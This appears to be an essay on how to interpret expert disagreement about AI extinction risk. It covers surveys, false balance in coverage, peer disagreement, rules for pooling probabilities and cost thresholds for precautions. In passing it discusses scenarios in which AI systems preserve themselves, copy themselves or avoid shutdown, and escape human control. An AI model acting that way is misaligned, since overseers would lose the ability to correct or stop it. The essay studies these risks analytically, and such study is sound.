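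Questions about policy may show a change in what experts want more clearly than probability estimates do. In 2023, about 35 percent of AI Impacts' respondents said they would be most optimistic if AI progress were slower over the next five years, and 38 percent if it were faster. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The incidents and warnings of 2026 may have changed opinion, but the surveys' questions also differ, since someone could want the leading companies to slow down and smaller projects to speed up.

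### What signatures show

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement placed extinction through AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Its hundreds of signatories included Hinton, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By signing, they accepted that the risk is real enough to deserve attention on that scale. The statement gives no probability or date. It also names no cause, so one signatory might have been thinking of a machine that escapes control and another of a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus. The statement doesn't call for a pause, a licensing law or any other particular policy.

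A list of signatures also doesn't show what share of the field holds a view. It can show that some serious people hold it, which is useful against the claim that nobody in the field does. But people who didn't sign may have disagreed, disliked the wording or never seen the statement. Finding out how common a view is requires asking a defined group whether they agree with the statement. Kestin and Soares collect three such polls. In July 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed. About 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, as did 93 percent of the people who came to hear Soares in 2026, asked before he spoke.

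The July 2026 letter from employees of the leading AI companies, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the US government to back international work on technical tools and forms of governance that could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. It asked for the means to slow this research but left open whether anyone should use them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, kept this distinction by writing that the tools were for slowing down "if it ever becomes necessary". A reader who saw only the words "AI slowdown plan" in the headline might think the employees wanted a slowdown now.

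The signatories' comments show that people can sign the same one-sentence request without sharing a forecast. Shengjia Zhao wrote that the companies are very close to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Laura Weidinger began more cautiously, with "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity", and objected to a race without assurances about safety or the public interest. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted to establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate.

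Governments have tried another way of summarising expert opinion. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired and more than 30 countries and international organisations supported. The report gives no single probability of catastrophe. Instead, it describes how experts disagree about the risk of humans losing control of AI. Some find such scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough, given their severity, to deserve attention now.

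The report's use of "some" doesn't show how many experts hold each view, since it could mean a tenth or a half. But the report avoids presenting a guess as a measurement, and it separates what the experts agree on from what they don't. It is more useful than a survey for learning what the experts disagree about, but less useful for judging whether a quoted person is typical.

### How many opinions are there?

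Two days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) presented nine AI experts who warned that AI could kill everyone soon, and noted that his post had prompted others to speak. Nine warnings are better evidence than one only if the other eight add something to the first.

Bayes' rule can express Goldman's point about the guru and his thousand followers. A follower who accepts whatever the guru accepts is certain to agree with him whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the follower's agreement doesn't change the reader's odds. If the follower would accept 95 percent of the guru's true claims but only 80 percent of the false ones, the ratio is about 1.2 (0.95 / 0.80), and his agreement adds a little support for the claim.

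Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that his formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Coady offers a qualified defence of going by the numbers. If people tend to abandon gurus who turn out to be wrong, for example, a large following is some evidence that a guru is reliable, even though no follower has checked the claim in question.

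Coady also thinks Goldman's principle is partly right, and explains why using what economists call information cascades. For example, diners might arrive one by one at two neighbouring restaurants, each diner with a private tip about which is better. If the first few happen to choose the same one, later diners may sensibly ignore their own tips and join them. A passer-by then learns almost nothing from the hundredth diner's choice.

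For the September warnings, it matters when people formed their views, not just when they announced them. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano didn't get his general worry from Coxon, since Grey and Segerie had listed him at 46 percent a year earlier. But people who have worked at the same few companies and read the same arguments may share the same mistakes. Zeteo also chose its nine because they were issuing warnings, so they were bound to agree.

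Most experts are neither clones nor strangers, and statisticians have a formula for cases in between. Suppose that *n* experts estimate the same quantity, that their errors are typically the same size, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. A correlation of 0 means that one expert's error reveals nothing about another's, and 1 means that all of them err together. If σ² is the variance of a single expert's error, the variance of the average's error is:

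σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

With *m* fully independent experts it would be σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts who would be as informative as the actual group:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 100 experts and a correlation of 0.2, this is 100 / 20.8, or about 5.

| Experts | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
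| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 2,778 | 2,778 | 19.9 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number of independent experts can't exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their errors, no matter how many take part. At a correlation of 0.2, going from 100 experts to the 2,778 in the AI Impacts survey barely increases that number. The larger survey is still useful because it measures more precisely what researchers think, but it doesn't bring their average answer much closer to the truth.

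Asking different kinds of people helps more than asking more people of the same kind. If the errors of 50 computer scientists and 50 historians had a correlation of 0.2 within each group but were unrelated between the groups, their opinions would be worth about nine independent ones, compared with about five for 100 computer scientists. Nobody can measure how correlated people's errors are about extinction through AI, since that would require knowing the right answer. But nearly all forecasters underestimated recent AI progress, which suggests that the correlation is well above zero.

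AI models themselves are an extreme case. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the 2023 question. The results indicate what models will tell a user who asks, but they are weak evidence about the risk because developers train their models on much of the same text, including reports of what researchers think. If the correlation between models were 0.5, the 241 models would count as about two independent opinions, and even those might largely repeat the human ones.

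### Hinton's two estimates

Lists of expert estimates of AI risk usually give Geoffrey Hinton's as 10 to 20 percent. In 2024 he explained that his own view of the risk was above 50 percent, and that he gave the lower figure to take account of others who think the danger is smaller. That is sensible for someone who respects his colleagues, but a reader who averages the published figure with those colleagues' estimates counts their opinions twice.

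An example with invented colleagues shows the size of the error. Suppose Hinton privately thinks 50 percent and four colleagues each think 5 percent. Hinton averages the five views and announces the result, 14 percent. A reader who then averages Hinton's 14 percent with the colleagues' four estimates of 5 percent gets 6.8 percent. Hinton's private view should have a weight of one-fifth, but it gets only one twenty-fifth.

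If the colleagues also adjust towards Hinton, all five published numbers will move closer together even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. Readers may take this for growing agreement. For combining several people's estimates, the figures they held before listening to one another are therefore better, where an interview reveals them. Someone who plans to rely on Hinton alone has a reason to prefer his adjusted figure, since it reflects more people's judgement. Surveys usually don't ask respondents whether they are giving their original or adjusted figure.

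### When two sides mislead

Journalists who can't judge a dispute often quote one person from each side, which produces false balance when experts aren't evenly divided. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff studied a random sample of 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of the articles that discussed the cause, 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that it is entirely natural. Another 35 percent presented both but stressed the human contribution. Only 6 percent presented the human contribution alone, although climate scientists had largely agreed on it for years.

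That study describes newspapers, so it can't show what readers believed afterwards. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke (2013) tested the effect on readers, using the false claim that vaccines cause autism. They randomly assigned 327 people to read an article that argued for a link, argued against one, presented both sides, or covered an unrelated topic. People who read the two-sided article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. The belief that experts disagreed seemed to explain much of their lower certainty.

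Readers may misjudge how much experts agree even when they are told how many are on each side. Derek Koehler (2016) tested this in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort the Public's Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* He showed all participants a complete count of how a panel of experts had divided on various issues, and some also read comments from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement overall and were worse at telling lopsided issues from evenly split ones. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy, even on issues where nearly all of them agreed. The comments added no information about how the panel had divided, but people seem to remember an argument between two experts more easily than a count.

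Telling readers which view most experts hold can still help. Patrice Kohl, Sharon Dunwoody and colleagues (2016) tested articles that reported conflicting claims but also explained how scientists were divided between them. The explanation reduced some of the uncertainty the conflict had created. Together with Koehler's result, this suggests that a number about expert opinion works best when the article explains it and doesn't give most of its space to a quarrel between two people.

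AI coverage can mislead in the same way by putting Yampolskiy opposite LeCun. A debate between two people who are each certain leaves out the most common position among researchers, which is uncertainty. Hardly any researchers hold a view like Yampolskiy's, many are closer to LeCun, and a large number are in between. In the 2023 survey, 64 percent gave some chance to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome. About 68 percent thought good outcomes were likelier than bad ones, yet nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5 percent chance to something as bad as extinction.

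### A consensus that isn't there

Many editors learned from covering climate change to report the consensus instead of staging debates. With AI risk, the same habit can lead them to report a consensus that doesn't exist, because experts haven't agreed on a probability. António Guterres made this mistake when he presented the 2023 warning as the view of scientists and experts in general.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a more careful example. It asserts a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat, citing the signed statement and the AI Impacts finding that 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The other 62 percent gave a lower chance. Someone may reasonably call a 5 percent chance of extinction a significant threat, and by that standard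 a majority would agree with the paper. But the consensus would then depend on the word "significant", which readers can take to mean different probabilities.

In TIME, Pillay (2024) wrote that AI researchers' views vary widely but that "they all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". The AI Impacts survey found that 70 percent wanted society to give such research a higher priority than it then had, while the other 30 percent wanted no increase. AI Impacts also defined safety research broadly enough to include work on making AI systems easier to understand, so support for it is weak evidence of what researchers think about the risk of extinction.

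Sceptics can just as easily give a false impression of consensus by quoting one survey result alone. In the 2023 survey, more than half of those who answered a question about public fears thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. But the typical respondent in the same survey gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something close to it, so the first result does not show that the field has dismissed the danger.

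A reporter can convey the spread of expert opinion in one sentence, such as "In 2023, the typical AI researcher who replied to a survey gave a 5 percent chance of human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, and more than four in ten gave at least 10 percent." If a reporter writes only "experts warn" or "experts dismiss", readers can look up who the experts were, how many others had the chance to answer, and what question they answered.

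## Forming a view when experts disagree deeply

When experts disagree, it helps to find out why, because knowing how their opinions are spread doesn't tell a reader what to believe. If one side hasn't read the other's arguments, a reader can lean towards the people who have. If both sides know the arguments and still disagree, the reader needs another way to decide.

### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field looked for the sources of disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10 percent) took part. They rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and reported how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning.

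The answers formed two clusters. The first group sees AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The second group sees advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives to preserve itself and gain control. On the statement about turning AIs off, safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9.

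Many people don't fit neatly into either cluster. About 43 percent of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, while 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both (43 + 77 − 100 = 20).

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it, since the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety. Of the respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people) well or fairly well, 15 percent thought people could always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But only about 26 people knew the term that well, so the 15 percent is about four people.

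Another term was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The correlation between knowing this term and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that belief (0.23²). The paper is also inconsistent about how many experts knew the term. According to the abstract, only 21 percent "had heard of" it, but in the results section 21 percent is the share who knew it well or fairly well. In a table, 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so the other 37 percent must have known at least a little about it. A reporter who relied on the abstract would therefore understate the experts' familiarity with the term.

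But the safety researchers in the survey may have been worried before they studied the arguments. There were about ten of them, mostly from a fellowship programme that also funded the survey, and such programmes attract people who are already worried. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compares AI risk specialists to philosophers of religion, most of whom believe in God. Few people would conclude from this that studying the arguments about God leads philosophers in general to believe.

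Field's survey included a small test of whether reading the arguments changes people's views. He randomly assigned people to read a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, one of two other warnings, or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. The reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 for each text, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

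Safety researchers knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning, so each side can accuse the other of lacking relevant knowledge.

### Months of argument

If people disagreed mainly because they were unfamiliar with one another's arguments, they should converge after studying them. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice, first in its 2022 tournament. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the median superforecaster put the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert at 3 percent.

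The AI experts disagreed even more among themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor report that a quarter of them gave 0.25 percent or less, below the typical superforecaster's estimate, and another quarter gave 12 percent or more.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two groups' failure to persuade each other would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. It is less puzzling if people were looking for support for what they already thought, which is safer when nobody can check a forecast for decades. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

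Participants suggested more ordinary reasons in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. They recalled hastily written notes, replies that took more than a week, and teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. The same discussion gives reasons to doubt that the experts represented their fields. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Forty-two percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement consider AI a leading threat to humanity.

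The second attempt, in April and May 2023, involved much closer discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls between 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

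| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median estimate at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk, so the small change wasn't due mainly to the debate. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

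Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer would on average narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent, though the change could be much larger in a particular case. The sceptics said that real demonstrations would move them more than theory, and they might give different estimates now, after the break-ins of 2026.

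The third row of the table shows much less disagreement because it covers a longer period and more kinds of harm, including a halving of the population and widespread misery. The sceptics expected the danger to be spread over a thousand years, while the concerned group expected most of it before 2100.

The two sides' numbers reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and expected people to fare badly against something more intelligent than themselves. They also trusted arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor way to forecast. 80,000 Hours adds that the two sides disagreed about how well humanity can coordinate and how much the world can withstand.

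The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, and its funder's staff helped find the concerned ones, so the size of the gap isn't evidence of how much AI experts in general disagree. But the study shows that informed people can spend weeks on the question, understand their opponents and still keep their views. A reader therefore can't assume that either side would change its mind if it read more.

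### When equals disagree

Philosophers have asked what people should do when they learn that they disagree with an epistemic peer, someone equally well informed and equally good at judging the question. In David Christensen's example, two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Both are usually reliable, so Christensen thinks each should become much less confident in their own answer and consider the two answers about equally likely.

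Adam Elga generalises this into the equal weight view. On this view, people should estimate how likely they and a peer each are to be right before looking at the disputed reasoning, and keep that estimate when they find that they disagree. Someone who treated every disagreement as the peer's mistake could conclude that he was the better judge without checking who was right.

Thomas Kelly objects that averaging two people's views ignores the evidence they started with. If one of them reasoned well and the other badly, it seems wrong to require the same concession from both. Averaging also can't correct a shared mistake. If two peers both say 90 percent when their evidence supports 20, they have no disagreement to settle, and averaging leaves them at 90. Kelly concludes that people should weigh the original evidence along with their peers' judgments of it.

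Elga doesn't think his view requires people to split the difference on every controversial subject. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related moral questions too, so neither considers the other a peer on the subject. Field's two clusters seem to disagree in a similar way, since people who think of AI as a tool believe the other side is wrong about goals, off switches and catastrophe. This may explain how both sides can keep their views without obviously breaking Elga's rule.

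None of this justifies a newspaper reader in sticking to their initial view. Kelly's view favours whoever reasoned well from the evidence, but a novice can't tell who that was. Readers are also not the experts' peers, so they have more reason than the experts do to give up their first impressions.

### Modesty and its critics

Gregory Lewis, a former doctor, takes this line of thought further than most. He thinks people should work out what an idealised consensus of the relevant experts would be and believe that, giving their own impression no more weight than that of anyone else who knows as much. Suppose a stranger says he has searched the internet for two hours and decided that Iraq has no chemical weapons. Most people would hardly change their minds. Lewis argues that you should give the same search no more weight if you did it yourself.

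Lewis admits that his method is hard to apply, because people can pick their experts to get the answer they want. Most philosophers don't believe in God, but most theologians and most specialists in the philosophy of religion do. People can choose experts on AI risk in the same way, consulting superforecasters for a low estimate or safety researchers for a high one.

Oliver Habryka, who works on online discussion platforms, accepts much of this but objects to applying such modesty everywhere. If an amateur claims to have overturned an established result in mathematics, it is safe to assume he is wrong, because mathematicians have methods that demonstrably work. Habryka knows of no large group of experts who reliably get questions about international politics right, so he would give the amateur on Iraq perhaps a 20 or 30 percent chance of being right. He also thinks that hearing how a friend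 who reasons well reached a conclusion can be better evidence than an expert's opinion alone.

American intelligence agencies were wrong about Iraq's weapons. That supports Habryka's doubts about the experts, but it doesn't make two hours of searching a reliable method. Estimating the risk of extinction from AI is more like assessing Iraq's weapons than like doing mathematics, because nobody has a proven method for it. A reader can therefore defer less to experts than Lewis recommends, but she has no reason to trust her own estimate more than theirs.

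The simplest way to be modest is to follow the majority. Condorcet's jury theorem shows why this can work. If 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. But if each person's chance is only 40 percent, the majority will be wrong just as often. With AI, nobody knows whether each expert is more likely to be right or wrong, and the experts don't judge independently.

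In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers to judge both sides' arguments for themselves rather than count opinions. They see the disagreement as a sign of an immature field. They argue that immaturity usually makes a technology safer (physicists who are still arguing about the nature of matter can't build an atomic bomb, for example), but that AI companies can train ever more capable systems without understanding how they work. They compare this to physicists setting off larger and larger explosions while still disagreeing about the basics.

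This is a good reply to anyone who finds the disagreement reassuring. But an immature field's forecasts are less reliable in both directions, and that includes the forecast that everyone will die. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves count experts when they point out that two of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for founding modern AI are outspoken about the danger.

One advantage of judging the arguments over counting expert opinions is that an argument's strength doesn't depend on whom a reader asks. The main drawback is that novices judge arguments badly, as the easiness effect suggests, and tend to agree with whatever they read last. In *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, a doctoral student who studies the subject reports having this problem too. The student pays more attention to signs that can be assessed without settling the whole dispute, such as a sceptic conceding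 part of the other side's case.

### Pooling three estimates

Someone who doesn't want to choose between experts can pool their probabilities, combining them into one with a rule such as the arithmetic mean or the median. If three experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1, 5 and 50 percent, the arithmetic mean is about 18.4 percent and the median is 5 percent.

Another common rule is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The three probabilities correspond to odds of 1/999, 1/19 and 1. Their product is 1/18,981, and its cube root is about 1/26.7. Odds of 1 to 26.7 are a probability of 1/27.7, or about 3.6 percent.

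Each rule depends on an assumption about the experts. The arithmetic mean is right for a reader who thinks one of the three experts has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be that expert. The median suits a reader who trusts the middle of the group and suspects that extreme answers are careless or exaggerated. The median would stay at 5 percent even if the most worried expert said 99 percent instead of 50.

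The geometric mean of odds suits experts who have studied the same evidence and are as likely to overestimate the odds tenfold as to underestimate them tenfold. It also handles new evidence consistently. If every expert learns something that doubles their odds, the pooled odds double too, which generally isn't true of the arithmetic mean of probabilities. Its weakness is that a single estimate of zero makes the pooled odds zero, whatever the other experts think.

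The table shows how much the result depends on the rule and on the choice of experts.

| Experts' estimates | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 5%, 50% | 18.4% | 5% | 3.6% |
| 0.0001%, 5%, 50% | 18.3% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 0.1%, 5%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 31.0% | 50% | 12.2% |
| 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 5%, 50% | 11.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

In the second row, the most sceptical expert lowers his estimate from one in a thousand to one in a million. This hardly affects the arithmetic mean but cuts the geometric mean of odds to about a tenth of its previous value. In the last two rows, the panel has two more experts from one side, and the median becomes that side's estimate.

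People have argued over these rules in real estimates of AI risk. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates estimated the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent and argued that "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. A critic discussing the essay accepted the geometric mean as a default but thought Bates was far too confident that it was correct. The reply conceded that there was also a reasonable argument for simple means.

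Experts' opinions can also add up instead of averaging out. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, takes two experts who put a catastrophe at 15 and 20 percent. If both studied the same articles, the geometric mean of their odds gives about 17 percent. But suppose they have independent evidence, and the rest of each expert's 100 percent is evidence that there will be no catastrophe. Both then have more evidence against a catastrophe than for it, and Lohn's calculation gives only 4.2 percent:

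0.15 × 0.20 / (0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.80) = 0.042

If the rest is ignorance instead, neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe. Belief in a catastrophe, meaning how far the evidence supports it, is then 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32 percent. The same two answers can therefore yield 4, 17 or 32 percent, depending on what the experts meant and where they got their information. A report that gives only a pooled number leaves out these details, which readers need to judge it.

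### Can such numbers guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no rule for combining forecasts can help, because the average of several guesses is still a guess. They point to the lack of comparable past cases, and they also argue that governments need reasons they can explain to the public. For example, a government that bans companies from releasing their AI models openly burdens people who may reasonably reject the forecast behind the ban.

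They also argue that a good track record can't show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1 percent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold. They calculate that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

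A result from the Forecasting Research Institute supports their doubts. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on experts, who have usually thought about the question before, but nobody in the discussion could say how much smaller.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. If they had to trust anyone's figures, they would trust the superforecasters', because research has found that forecasting experts beat specialists. A commenter on *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* says that the main study behind this claim used a different method to combine each group's forecasts, and that the groups did about equally well when both used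 prediction markets. The tournament's near-term results don't clearly favour the superforecasters either.

One response to this disagreement is to suspend judgement about the probability. That avoids the false precision of a pooled figure, but people still have to decide how to act. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in their claim that restrictions on AI are unnecessary. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, also replies that such probabilities can be useful for policy. Hickman works for Metaculus, a forecasting website, so she has a stake in the answer.

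In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) argues against dismissing the risk from AI. He finds it unreasonable either to be confident that the risk is negligible or to think it is fine to ignore a risk that isn't. To be confident that the risk is negligible, someone would have to know that superintelligent AI is far off or that people would control it, and experts disagree about both. His argument doesn't depend on the risk being high, so the unreliability of the high estimates doesn't defeat it.

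But his argument doesn't show that any particular precaution would work, and the same reasoning could seem to justify worrying about anything nobody can rule out. AI differs from an alien invasion in that large companies are trying to build the technology and some leading scientists in the field are alarmed. These facts are a reason to take the risk seriously, but they don't tell us how probable it is.

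A reader can hold a range of probabilities instead of a single number or no number at all. Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die of which someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the low end of the range for rolling a star, called belief, is 1/6, or 17 percent. Up to four sides could have stars, so the high end, called plausibility, is 4/6, or 67 percent. Someone who assumed that the hidden sides were like the visible ones would say 1/3, but that single figure wouldn't show that half the die was unseen. Lohn wants policymakers to ask experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and, separately, how strong it is against one. The answers would still be guesses, but they would show whether a low number came from reassuring evidence or from a lack of evidence.

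Ranges can become too wide to be useful. *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk* gives a 5 to 95 percent chance of AI reaching human level at certain key tasks in 10 to 40 years, and a 0.1 to 95 percent chance of permanent catastrophe if it does. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together puts the overall chance of catastrophe by this route between 0.005 and about 90 percent. People can also quietly pick whichever end of a range suits them. Giving a range is more honest if informed people defend the estimates at both ends, and if the person giving it says what evidence would narrow it.

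### Acting on a range

A decision often depends only on whether the probability is above some threshold. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe without a precaution, *f* the fraction of that risk the precaution removes, *L* the loss in a catastrophe and *C* the precaution's cost. The precaution is worth its cost if *p* × *f* × *L* is greater than *C*, so the threshold is:

*p* = *C* / (*f* × *L*)

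As a rough illustration, suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion or so people alive today, and value each life at $1 million, far less than American regulators do. The loss is then $8 quadrillion. The table compares two invented precautions, a research and testing programme and a long halt to AI development.

| | Programme | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10 billion | $10 trillion |
| Share of the risk it removes | 1% | 20% |
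| Threshold | 0.0125% | 0.625% |
| Expected benefit if the risk is 0.1% | $80 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| Expected benefit if the risk is 5% | $4 trillion | $80 trillion |
| Expected benefit if the risk is 50% | $40 trillion | $800 trillion |

The programme is worth its cost on all three experts' estimates, so people who accept the other figures can support it without settling who is right. The halt is worth its cost at 5 and 50 percent but not at the sceptic's 0.1 percent, so the decision on it depends on whether to pool the estimates or side with the sceptic. The choice of pooling rule doesn't matter here, because all three pooled results (18.4, 5 and 3.6 percent) are above both thresholds.

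Narayanan and Kapoor warn against calculations that treat extinction as infinitely bad, since any nonzero probability would then justify any cost. This calculation uses a finite loss, so at a risk of one in a million, the programme's expected benefit is only $80 million, far below its cost. Some superforecasters' estimates are also close enough to zero to fall below the threshold, so "the whole range" includes only the estimates someone has decided to take seriously.

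The least reliable number is probably the share of the risk that a precaution removes, which can be as hard to estimate as the risk itself. At a risk of 0.1 percent, the programme has to remove at least an eighth of one percent of that risk to be worth its cost, and a programme that removes none of it isn't worth its cost however high the risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. If they are right, a halt would be a mistake even for someone who puts the risk at 50 percent. People who argue about p(doom) may therefore need to argue instead about how much a precaution would reduce the risk.

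The measures most likely to make sense whichever side is right are cheap or useful for other reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Secure test environments are one example, because the break-ins of 2026 affected real organisations, and preventing more of them would be useful even if nothing worse ever happens. Independent tests for dangerous abilities are another. Both sides in the 2023 study said the results would inform them, and even a test that found nothing would have some value because it would make the concerned side less worried. In the tournament, superforecasters and experts both ranked AI as a priority for extra resources, despite their different estimates of the risk.

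The same approach works for private decisions, such as whether to pay into a pension. A 5 percent risk of catastrophe before retirement makes each pound saved worth about 5 percent less, which is hardly a reason to stop saving. At 0.1 percent the difference is trivial. Only someone whose risk estimate is near the top of the range has much reason to change plans.

### Disputes about values

Some people who seem to disagree about the risk differ mainly on how much risk is acceptable. Lina Khan, when she led the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. By contrast, a participant in the sceptical group of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study thought a 1 percent chance that 60 percent of humanity would die called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance, because both were well above an acceptable level.

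The invented figure of $1 million per life is also a value judgement. The calculation counts only people now alive, and including people who might be born later would lower both thresholds. Whether possible future people should count, and how much, is a moral question that experts can't answer from their knowledge of neural networks.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restrictions depends partly on the political principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Someone else might place it on AI companies, since they expose everyone to a risk that most people never agreed to. Better forecasts wouldn't settle which principle is right.

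Values and factual beliefs may also influence each other. Field found that agreement with the claim that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI averaged 3.4 out of 5 among people who wanted machines better than the best human scientists soon, and 1.8 among those who never wanted such machines. Believing that we can always turn AI off may make people willing to develop it faster, or people who already want faster development may find that claim easier to believe.

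A reader can tell whether people disagree about the probability of disaster or about how much risk is acceptable by asking what each would support if the other's probability were correct. If a sceptic would still oppose a halt to AI development at 5 percent, or a worried person would still demand one at 0.1 percent, they are divided by how much risk they would accept rather than by the probability. Someone with a fatal disease that faster AI research might cure could reasonably accept more risk than a healthy parent of young children, even if they agreed on the probability.

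## How coverage changes public opinion and policy

How much risk a country accepts is a political decision, so it matters whether media warnings change what voters and officials think. Landymore (2026) concluded that they had in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, which appeared ten days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. Landymore reported a new Politico poll and wrote that the public was largely "buying what AI leaders are saying".

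The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that the polling firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. When asked about the risk of advanced AI destroying humanity, 17 percent chose "almost certain", 20 percent "significant" and 26 percent "moderate". In total, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk.

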